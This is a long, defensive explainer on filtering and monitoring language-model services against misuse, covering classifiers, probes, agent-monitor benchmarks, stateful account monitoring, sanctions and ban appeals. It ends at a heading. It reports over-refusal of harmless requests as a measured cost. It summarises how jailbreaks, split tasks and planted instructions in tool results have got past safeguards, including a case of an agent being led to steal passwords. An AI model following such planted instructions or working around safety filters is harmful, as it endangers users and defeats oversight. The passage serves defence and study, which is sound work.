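An operator can hold text back until the filter has scored it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a whole 500-token answer makes the user wait ten seconds. Holding back only the latest 50 tokens delays the text by one second, and the filter can still withhold those 50 if it finds them harmful.

Harmful output can do more damage when it comes from an agent, because agents produce commands as well as text. A filter can cut off text partway through a sentence, but it can't recall an email or restore a deleted database. It therefore has to finish checking a command before the command runs, even if that slows the agent down.

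### Three designs

An output classifier processes only the model's answer, so hundreds of demonstrations in the model's input can't influence it directly. However, it can't resolve the question about the medicines.

An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the input, including which medicines the user named. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Anthropic that evaluates the prompt first and then the answer, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. But the classifier is a language model that reads the same demonstrations as the main model, and both demonstrations and harmless retrieved text have misled guard models.

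A probe reads the main model's activations during generation, as the Gemini probes do for inputs. Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads every layer and averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so that one stray token can't stop an answer. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

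Demonstrations could also mislead a probe. In two small models, they shifted the activations of harmful requests to the harmless side. A probe that keeps running while the model answers has another chance to detect the harm, but how well this works on long attacks is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues truncated inputs to 20,000 tokens in their probe comparisons, less than a third of the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

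### Refusals, cost and robustness

After the bounty program, Sharma and colleagues built a more practical pair of input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. On an automated set of jailbreaks, these cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

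Cunningham and colleagues compared an updated version of that pair with three newer systems. Testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious bypass if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious bypasses | Production traffic refused |
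|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores decides those cases. The clearest gain is the saving in computing. If the older pair adds about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, and the last system uses 3.5% of that addition, it adds slightly under 1%, which agrees with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

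The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found about four bypasses in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. That is better evidence, although the researchers changed the questions and the bounties partway through.

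The paper also contrasts its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. The new design explains little of that drop, because the older pair's refusal rate was only 0.073% in the paper's own comparison.

Determined attackers can do much better than these testers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The attack reduced the models' ability by less than 5%.

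An operator should also check which harms a filter covers. The four systems in the table screen for content that helps with weapons of mass destruction. A filter trained for that purpose can't be expected to stop the insults or the deceptive and discriminatory answers that many-shot attacks elicited from Claude 2.0.

### What a 5% false-positive rate means

Reflection AI's probe for its Beam model detected 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe reads answers as well as requests. In the speed tests by Alfano and colleagues, users received each token only after the probe had scored it.

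The team also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. The share of all attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Most detections came before the answer began, so in this test the probe worked mainly as an input check. The attacker had no feedback from the probe. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged, and a more persistent attacker might find these gaps.

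The actual false-positive rate on harmless test sessions was 5.44%. At a rate of 5%, a programmer who runs 20 harmless sessions a day would have about one interrupted. A service with a million sessions a day, of which 1,000 were harmful, would flag nearly 50,000 harmless ones. Even if it caught 93% of the harmful sessions, only about one flag in 55 would be correct.

Alfano and colleagues set the threshold on difficult harmless sessions, and ordinary work may trigger fewer flags. At the 0.56% rate they measured on coding sessions, about one flag in seven would be correct. That is enough to justify a closer look at a session, but not enough to treat its user as an attacker.

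*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes a deployed system with a rate near this level. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including both correct and false flags. The system sent those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than leaving them unanswered. Even so, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

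Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Developers can reduce false flags without just changing the threshold. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

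Published false-positive rates can understate how often harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it counts only blocked uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. It therefore excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, although these blocks inconvenience users just as much. The current model, Fable 5.2, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

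### Judging the action and the moment

A filter for an agent can judge either the text in a session or what the agent does in response. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) compares these approaches by testing 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some records, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, a web page, email or other tool result contains a planted instruction.

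They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful record a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful records score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. The harmful record scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

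Two of the monitors used the same model, Gemma 4, and read the same full history. On planted instructions, the one that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.99. They differed because the harmless records also contain planted instructions, which the agent refuses to follow, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction will flag both kinds of record. On the split tasks, where the harmless records contained no attack, the two monitors scored about the same, 0.96 and 0.95.

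A many-shot input could cause the same confusion, since the harmful demonstrations are in the input whether or not the model imitates them. The benchmark doesn't test this because it contains no many-shot inputs, and Pramod and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

AUC also doesn't measure when a monitor first flags an attack. In one record, the agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25, collects passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the attack.

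The monitor with the best timing on split tasks caught 93% of the attacks with at most 10% of harmless records flagged, but its first flag fell inside that window in only 50% of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. On planted instructions, where the window is typically two messages long, the action monitor's first flag was on time in 95% of cases.

Even when the monitors judged actions, most of the models used as monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the records in which an agent refused at the first harmful step. An operator would therefore need to check what the agent did before counting a flag as a successful attack. The rates may differ in real products, because a single Gemma model wrote the agents' replies and simulated their tools.

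### Whether two checks add up

Suppose an input check misses 20% of attacks and an output check misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the input check × share of those that the output check also misses

Out of 1,000 attacks, the input check lets 200 through. If the output check misses 10% of all attacks and its misses are spread evenly, it misses 20 of these 200. But its 100 misses may not be spread evenly. If 80 of them are among the 200, the two checks together miss 8% of attacks, four times what multiplying their miss rates predicts. If all 100 are among the 200, the two checks miss 10%, and the input check adds no protection.

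The two checks' errors are likely to overlap when both are language models trained on the same examples with the same definition of harm. Both could fail on an unfamiliar subject or language, or be misled by the same retrieved documents. Attackers make this worse by discarding attempts that either check blocks and building on those that pass both.

Sharma and colleagues tested the layers on a sample of prompts from their bounty program. The attack success rate was about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the successful attacks that remained after the input check.

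Using different kinds of check can reduce the overlap between them. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by score, the rankings from their probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

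An operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same attacks, without letting the first block anything, and counting the attacks that neither flags. It should also run both on harmless requests and count those that either flags. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and either can block an answer, together they block almost 2% of harmless requests when their errors are independent, and 1% when they flag the same requests.

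## Linking flagged requests to accounts

Each check so far applies to a single request, and one flag is weak evidence about the person who sent the request. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, only between one in 55 and one in seven flags were correct. An operator needs more evidence before acting against an account, and it has to link each flag to the right person.

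### What to record

For every flag, the operator should keep an entry like this one, from an invented company whose staff search a shared document store:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The company's API key | Identifies the customer |
| End user | A random ID for one employee | Separates this person from colleagues who share the key |
| Document source and uploader | Forum export, version 3, uploaded by a different employee | Separates the person asking from the person who supplied the text |
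| Detector version | Input audit 12 | Lets the operator cancel flags from a faulty version |
| Score and threshold | 0.83 against 0.75 | Lets the operator recount after changing the threshold |
| Final request | Asks for a summary | Gives a first indication of purpose |
| Action taken | Left out the passage and answered | Shows what the user received |

Zhang and colleagues propose a log that links each user, query and retrieved document. They intend it to catch searches that return files the user isn't allowed to see, but it would also show which query retrieved a harmful passage and who submitted it. They also recommend logging the rules behind each refusal or redaction, because this can reveal an update that disabled a working filter.

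An update can also make a detector too strict, so the entry should include the detector's version. Suppose a faulty release raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 2% for a week. An honest user who sends 50 requests that week would get one false flag on average, instead of 0.05. If the operator knows which version produced each flag, it can delete that week's flags and run the old detector on the same requests.

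### Many users behind one key

A business that builds a product on a provider's model may send all its users' requests through one API key, so the provider sees a single account. Suppose the business has 5,000 users who each send 200 harmless requests a month, and the provider's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those requests. That produces 1,000 false flags a month on the key. If one user also makes 20 harmful requests and the detector catches 14, the total rises by only 1.4%. The provider can't tell which user sent them, and if it blocks the key because of the total, it also cuts off 4,999 users who did nothing wrong.

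OpenAI's safety identifier is a string that a business attaches to a request to mark which of its users sent it. OpenAI advises businesses to hash the username or email address, and to send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains that the identifier lets OpenAI give more specific feedback about violations. The string has to stay the same for each user, and a business that uses several OpenAI interfaces has to send it through each one separately.

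If a business doesn't send user identifiers with its requests, and those requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns errors and sends the business a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, OpenAI cuts off the whole business's access to the model, usually after seven days. Identifiers let OpenAI delay one user's answers while it runs further checks, or block only that user, though the business can still lose access after repeated violations.

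OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Its documentation says the restrictions currently apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A business therefore can't rely on OpenAI to find a user who submits demonstrations of insults or fraud, and has to keep its own count.

A session ID may last only one visit, so flags from a returning visitor may never be counted together. Anyone with a list of likely addresses can easily reverse a plain hash of an email address by hashing each address on the list and looking for a match. A random internal ID, or a hash that includes a secret key, protects users better.

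### When someone else supplied the document

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells businesses to associate every upload with a user. In a shared store, this keeps the operator from blaming the wrong person.

For example, the company assistant answers 20,000 questions a day and retrieves a planted page of harmful demonstrations for 5% of them. If 2,000 employees ask ten questions each, the average employee encounters the page once every two days. A system that assigns each flag to the person asking would give that employee five flags in ten working days, while the person who planted the page might have none.

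The operator should therefore count submissions separately from exposures. A submission is harmful text that someone typed, pasted or uploaded, and an exposure is harmful text that a search returned to someone. Only submissions count as evidence against a person. The planted page is one submission by its uploader, however many searches return it. It is also better to count a folder of 200 old chat logs uploaded at once as one submission, since the person made only one decision.

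The person who uploaded a text may not have written it, and an automatic connector can import a public page that no account holder chose. If several people edit a wiki page, the operator has to compare its saved versions to find out who added the demonstrations. If a connector imported the text, there may be no account to act against, and the sensible step is to stop importing from that source.

The final request can still count against the person who made it. An employee who asks for another harmful answer in the same pattern has made a harmful request, regardless of who planted the page.

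### How stateful monitoring began

Stateful monitoring weighs a user's earlier requests as well as the current one. An early version protected image classifiers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to catch people producing adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look the same to a person but make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who sees only the labels typically has to send thousands of nearly identical images to find one that works. The detector looks for that pattern:

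1. It saves each user's images for a limited time, in the form of short numerical codes that are close together for images that look alike.
2. When a new image arrives, it finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the user. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.
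4. It then clears the history, and the operator can ban the account.

One standard attack took about 14,700 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times. Another took about 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. The detector flagged both about once every 51 queries, which is almost the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images for comparison.

Both attacks still succeeded every time, but if every flag closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds of accounts to produce one adversarial example. Even when the researchers disguised the similarity between the images in one of the attacks, that attack set off at least a hundred flags on average.

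*Blacklight* (2020), which presents a competing detector, points out that the original had run only on small datasets. The original also reset after every flag, so it caught only a small share of an attack's queries and was vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attackers have since evaded similarity-based detectors, including Blacklight. That paper adds another signal, based on how the classifier's results change over a sequence of queries.

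A many-shot attack needs far fewer queries than these image attacks, and a single input may be enough. A monitor for language models therefore can't wait for 50 near-copies. It has to combine evidence from a few suspicious requests that may not resemble each other.

### Reading one user's requests together

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this kind in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They were mainly concerned with people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, which checks on single requests tend to miss.

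Brown and colleagues had a guard model, Llama Guard 3, score every request for harm, and their monitor kept the 30 highest-scoring requests from each user's whole history in a buffer. This prevented a run of harmless requests from pushing earlier harmful ones out of view, as would happen if the monitor read only the most recent requests. With each new request, a language model read the buffer, from most to least harmful, and labeled the user as harmful or benign. If the label was harmful, the system denied further requests.

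The researchers tested the 30-request buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Adding the buffer raised the AUC of a fine-tuned Llama Guard from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model seems to have been better at detecting what the 30 requests had in common.

At an AUC of 0.86, about 140,000 out of a million honest users would rank above the average abusive one. Real traffic would probably be easier to sort, because the harmless requests in this test came from biology questions close to the harmful ones. But the result is at best a reason to look at an account more closely.

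The false-positive rate also rose considerably when abusive users mixed in many harmless requests. The buffer makes honest people who use the service a lot look worse than those who do the same kind of work but use it less. Someone with 30 requests is judged on all of them, while someone with 400 is judged on only the most suspicious 7.5%. An operator should compare users with others who have sent a similar number of requests.

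The monitor also needs a stable identifier for each user, so someone who moves between accounts can escape it, though at some cost.

Brown and colleagues didn't test many-shot attacks, and their buffer would need changes to handle them. The longest attacks on Claude 2.0 were nearly 70,000 tokens each, so 30 of them would total about two million tokens, more than fits in most models' context windows. The buffer could instead store each input's final request, the number of demonstrations and a few samples of them.

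### Patterns across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a later monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. A standard monitor first scores each request, and the system then places it in a cluster with similar earlier requests. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This last step is rare, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

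The researchers hid cyberattacks spread over several accounts in a stream of harmless traffic. When there were ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.7% of harmless conversations. When there were a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. A real service may have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic than either test.

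Six testers who knew how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different user IDs. This is encouraging for detecting many-shot attacks, since someone who has assembled a long set of demonstrations has a reason to reuse it. Ambiguous examples also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms, which is an argument for letting old flags expire.

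Requests in a cluster are alike, but they may come from different people. *RAW* (2026), which studies how users react to refusals in real chat logs, describes a family of roleplay jailbreak templates in circulation. Two variants in that family had almost identical moderation scores. If a template spreads on a forum, many unrelated people may submit it, some out of curiosity. To connect accounts to one person, an operator needs other evidence, such as a shared payment method.

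### Repeated refusals and what the user obtained

Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused, since someone trying to get past a refusal often sends small variations. They also suggest looking for sudden changes of purpose within a session, such as a move from general questions to requests for sensitive data.

People also resubmit prompts for innocent reasons. One user in *RAW* sent the same yes-or-no question twice in a month, and the model refused it once and answered it once. Another resubmitted a well-known jailbreak template word for word. In the part of the logs that contained this template, 455 of 739 matched pairs of prompts were nearly identical. A near-duplicate is therefore most useful as a signal when the refused request was clearly harmful, because using it after a mistaken refusal penalizes the user for trying again.

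In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose tracking what a user has obtained instead of what the user seems to want. Experts list the components of each type of attack, and after every session the system marks those the user received from the model or its tools. The marks accumulate across sessions, and the system flags a user who has received a set share of the components for any one attack. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add no marks, so they can't dilute the evidence. Reviewers get a specific finding, such as six of eight components, which is easier to check than a harm score.

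Linking flagged requests to accounts could help separate a moderator from an attacker, because a moderator who submits hateful posts gets back only labels. But the method works best for harms that have distinct parts, which insults and discriminatory advice lack. The marks are also permanent, so a chemistry teacher could collect enough of them over several years to trigger a flag. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses only one user ID.

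### How many flags are enough

A simpler approach is to act when an account reaches a set number of flags. How well this works depends on how rare misuse is. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks, which can make some scores misleading.

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Each honest account sends 200 requests a month, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 0.2 requests per account on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest account gets at least k flags in a month is approximately:

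1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2! + … + 0.2^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Each abusive account makes 20 harmful attempts in the month, and the detector flags each attempt with probability 0.7. Each account therefore averages 14 flags, and nearly all 100 accounts reach five flags.

| Flags needed | Honest accounts caught | Abusive accounts caught | Share of caught accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 181,000 | 100 | 0.06% |
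| 3 | About 1,150 | 100 | 8% |
| 5 | About 2 | 100 | 98% |

By this calculation, five flags seem almost enough to prove abuse. The drawback of this threshold is that someone who makes only six attempts reaches it just 42% of the time. An operator might still be tempted to suspend every account that reaches it.

The result depends on errors being independent. The service might also have 1,000 honest content moderators who each send 200 requests a month. Because they submit harmful text for labeling, the detector wrongly flags 5% of their requests, or about ten a month each. About 970 of them would reach five flags. The service would then catch about 1,070 accounts, of which only about 9% are abusive.

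Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem:

| Flags needed | Other honest accounts caught | Moderators caught | Abusive accounts caught | Share that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 2 | About 970 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | About 540 | 98 | 15% |
| 15 | 0 | About 80 | 42 | 34% |

With a threshold of 15 flags, the service misses more than half of the abusive accounts, and two out of three accounts it flags are still innocent. Counting flags as a share of all requests doesn't help much either. If an abusive account also sends 180 harmless requests, the detector flags about 7% of its traffic, close to the 5% it flags for moderators.

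Repeated flags prove little when the same error causes all of them. The tenth flag on a moderator's account adds almost no evidence to the first, because the same kind of work triggered both. The flag count still helps decide which accounts to review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 1,070 accounts selected by flag count would take about 270 hours, while reviewing every account with a single flag would take 45,000 hours.

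Reviewers have to look at purpose, which the final requests should show quickly in most cases. Once a reviewer confirms that an account does moderation work, the operator can stop counting flags on its labeling requests. The operator should keep counting flags on the account's other requests, because an attacker could pose as a moderator or take over a moderator's account.

### The privacy cost of the logs

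A reviewer can't judge purpose from scores alone, so someone has to keep the requests' text, and perhaps read it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Business customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out.

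Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some organizations can't accept such terms because of their own security rules or promises to clients.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, but the text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem. The customer investigates using its own records and can share them to appeal.

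This protects confidential text, but it largely leaves the customer to judge a request's purpose. A responsible company can identify its own moderators better than OpenAI could, but a company behind the abuse has no reason to share the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans and that its technical details weren't public when it was announced.

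An operator's own logs can leak as well. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the logs' sensitive information is masked and monitoring who reads the logs, since repeated searches for one user's records may point to misuse by an employee. Logs of many-shot attacks need particular care because they contain working sets of harmful demonstrations. If a company indexes these logs for an internal assistant, it creates a document store containing harmful examples, which its audit is supposed to prevent.

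Storing less text reduces the privacy risk. The operator could delete full requests after 30 days and keep only each flag's entry, with the score, the detector version and a short description of the final request. A hash can later show that someone has resubmitted exactly the same document, but it can't find near-duplicates. Embeddings can find both. Chen, Carlini and Wagner stored only short codes, partly for privacy. But Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding, so an operator should protect and delete embeddings as carefully as the requests.

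## Suspending accounts and handling appeals

Once a reviewer confirms that a person keeps submitting harmful demonstrations, the operator has to decide what that person may still do. Refusing each harmful request leaves them free to try again, while a ban also stops them from using the service for honest purposes. Several other sanctions are stricter than refusal but milder than a ban.

### A ladder of sanctions

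*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of such measures. The paper addresses catastrophic risks that a developer discovers only after releasing a model, so the list includes shutting the model down. It also includes measures that an operator can apply to a single account: blocking particular users, limiting how often someone can send prompts, and shrinking the context window.

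For harmful demonstrations, a sensible ladder would look like this:

| Sanction | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A few flags on text the person submitted | Software |
| Rate limit | More flags after the warning, or many near-copies in a short time | Software |
| Loss of file uploads or long inputs | Repeated demonstrations that arrived by that route | Software, with a review on request |
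| Temporary suspension | Continued attempts, or one that could cause grave harm | Software for a day or two, then a reviewer |
| Ban | A reviewer's finding that the person repeatedly sought harmful answers | A reviewer |
| Report to authorities | A credible risk to someone's safety, or a legal duty to report | Senior staff with specialist advice |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions where harm can spread quickly and manual ones where the decision needs careful thought. That supports leaving the lower steps to software, since a mistaken warning does little harm and an operator can lift a rate limit in minutes.

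Rate limits that count prompts are a weak response to many-shot jailbreaking, because one prompt can contain the whole attack. A limit on tokens works better. The longest attacks on Claude 2.0 used nearly 70,000 tokens, so an account limited to 200,000 tokens a day could send only two attacks of that length.

Restricting an account to short inputs is the sanction that best fits this attack. A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for only about twenty demonstrations, too few to get past most of Claude 2.0's refusals. The limit has to cover the whole assembled input, or the person could spread the demonstrations over several turns. It is only a partial defense, because more demonstrations fit if they are shorter, and eliciting insults takes fewer of them. But someone who asks the service ordinary questions would hardly notice the limit, so it suits cases where the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

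O'Brien and colleagues also describe an allowlist of users who keep their access when others lose it. An operator could add content moderators and safety teams after verifying their identities. The paper advises developers to write possible restrictions into customers' contracts and to arrange a fallback in advance, so that a business whose access is cut still has a working product.

Current practice has fewer intermediate steps, at least in public documents. Anthropic lists warnings, suspension and termination. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes automated flagging, after which trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. If they find a bannable offense, the company aims to revoke access immediately and may also close the person's other accounts.

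*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. Suspending the account before warning the user stops the attempts sooner, but a warning first would be better for a content moderator, who could explain their work before losing access.

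### Reports to the authorities

Reporting a user to the police can harm an innocent person far more than a ban can, but failing to report can be worse still. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

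In a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral, and it would now refer that account.

The case didn't involve many-shot jailbreaking, but it shows that a ban and a report need different evidence. Five flagged inputs full of harmful demonstrations may prove that somebody is trying to break a model's safeguards, but not that anyone is in danger. A reviewer has to look for evidence of danger in the final requests and the account's other conversations, and may find it in an account with only one flag.

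### What the law requires

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even if the account has few flags. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the center in the first half of 2026, most of them after an upload matched a known image.

Article 14 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to act against users who use their services for illegal activities. In line with the law and its contract, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating the service. It must also keep records and report to the relevant authority. The article thus provides for graduated sanctions, but leaves the provider to decide how many violations lead to each one and how long a suspension lasts.

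Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must judge each case individually and consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person submitted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intention. These factors would also be useful for judging accounts with repeated flags, because the number or percentage of flagged submissions alone can't distinguish a moderator from an attacker.

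But the article probably doesn't apply to most conversations with a chatbot. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and a prompt in a private chat reaches nobody else. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act. Features that let users publish what they make are more likely to be covered than the chat. Many harmful demonstrations, such as insults or bad medical advice, also aren't manifestly illegal.

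The article could matter more for the third route, where someone plants demonstrations in text that other people's searches retrieve. A public forum is an online platform even if its owner has never run a language model. If the planted text is illegal, the forum may have to suspend the person who keeps posting it, although the act exempts small companies from this duty. Platforms also have to give reasons for a suspension and offer a way to complain, and they can't decide complaints by software alone.

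### What Anthropic's figures show

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Anthropic also gives appeal figures for July to December 2025, and No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign for better appeals, repeats the company's ban count for that period. An earlier edition (Anthropic, 2025) covers late 2024.

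| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, between the first two rows, Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals.

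The figures in the last column could be higher or lower than the error rate for all bans. Someone who knows they did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who opened fifty accounts to resell access, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed bans than among bans in general. Reviewers may also reject some good appeals, which would lower the figures.

Dividing the 42,000 successful appeals by all 11.4 million bans gives 0.4%, but that isn't an error rate either, because it treats every ban that nobody appealed as correct. If Anthropic wrongly banned exactly 42,000 accounts and all their owners appealed and won, the true error rate would be 0.4%. If instead 5% of the bans were wrong, or 570,000, and only one in fourteen of those owners appealed successfully, the published figures would look almost the same. If every overturned ban was a mistake, 0.4% is roughly the minimum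 error rate, and the figures set no useful maximum.

The sharp rise in 2026 is also hard to interpret. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both of the last two periods, but the success rate tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of people. Part of the increase could also come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In the first half of 2025, the hub's description of enforcement mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but it now includes breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries.

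None of these figures covers repeated harmful inputs alone. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the Usage Policy as one reason for a ban, alongside signing up from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service, but the hub doesn't divide the total by reason. Readers therefore can't tell from the hub how many people Anthropic banned for many-shot jailbreaking, or for jailbreaking of any kind. The hub also counts accounts, so a person who lost fourteen accounts may be counted fourteen times.

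To estimate its error rate, an operator can draw a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed, and have reviewers judge them without knowing the original decision. If they found 50 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The operator should publish a separate rate for each reason for banning, since the error rate for bans based on a user's location can't be used to estimate the rate for bans over harmful demonstrations.

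Reviewing 11.4 million bans at 15 minutes each would take 2.85 million hours, so software probably made most of these decisions. Reviewing all 398,000 appeals at the same rate would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working for six months. A large company can afford that, which is a good reason to require a person to review appeals even when software imposes the ban.

### A disputed ban at OpenAI

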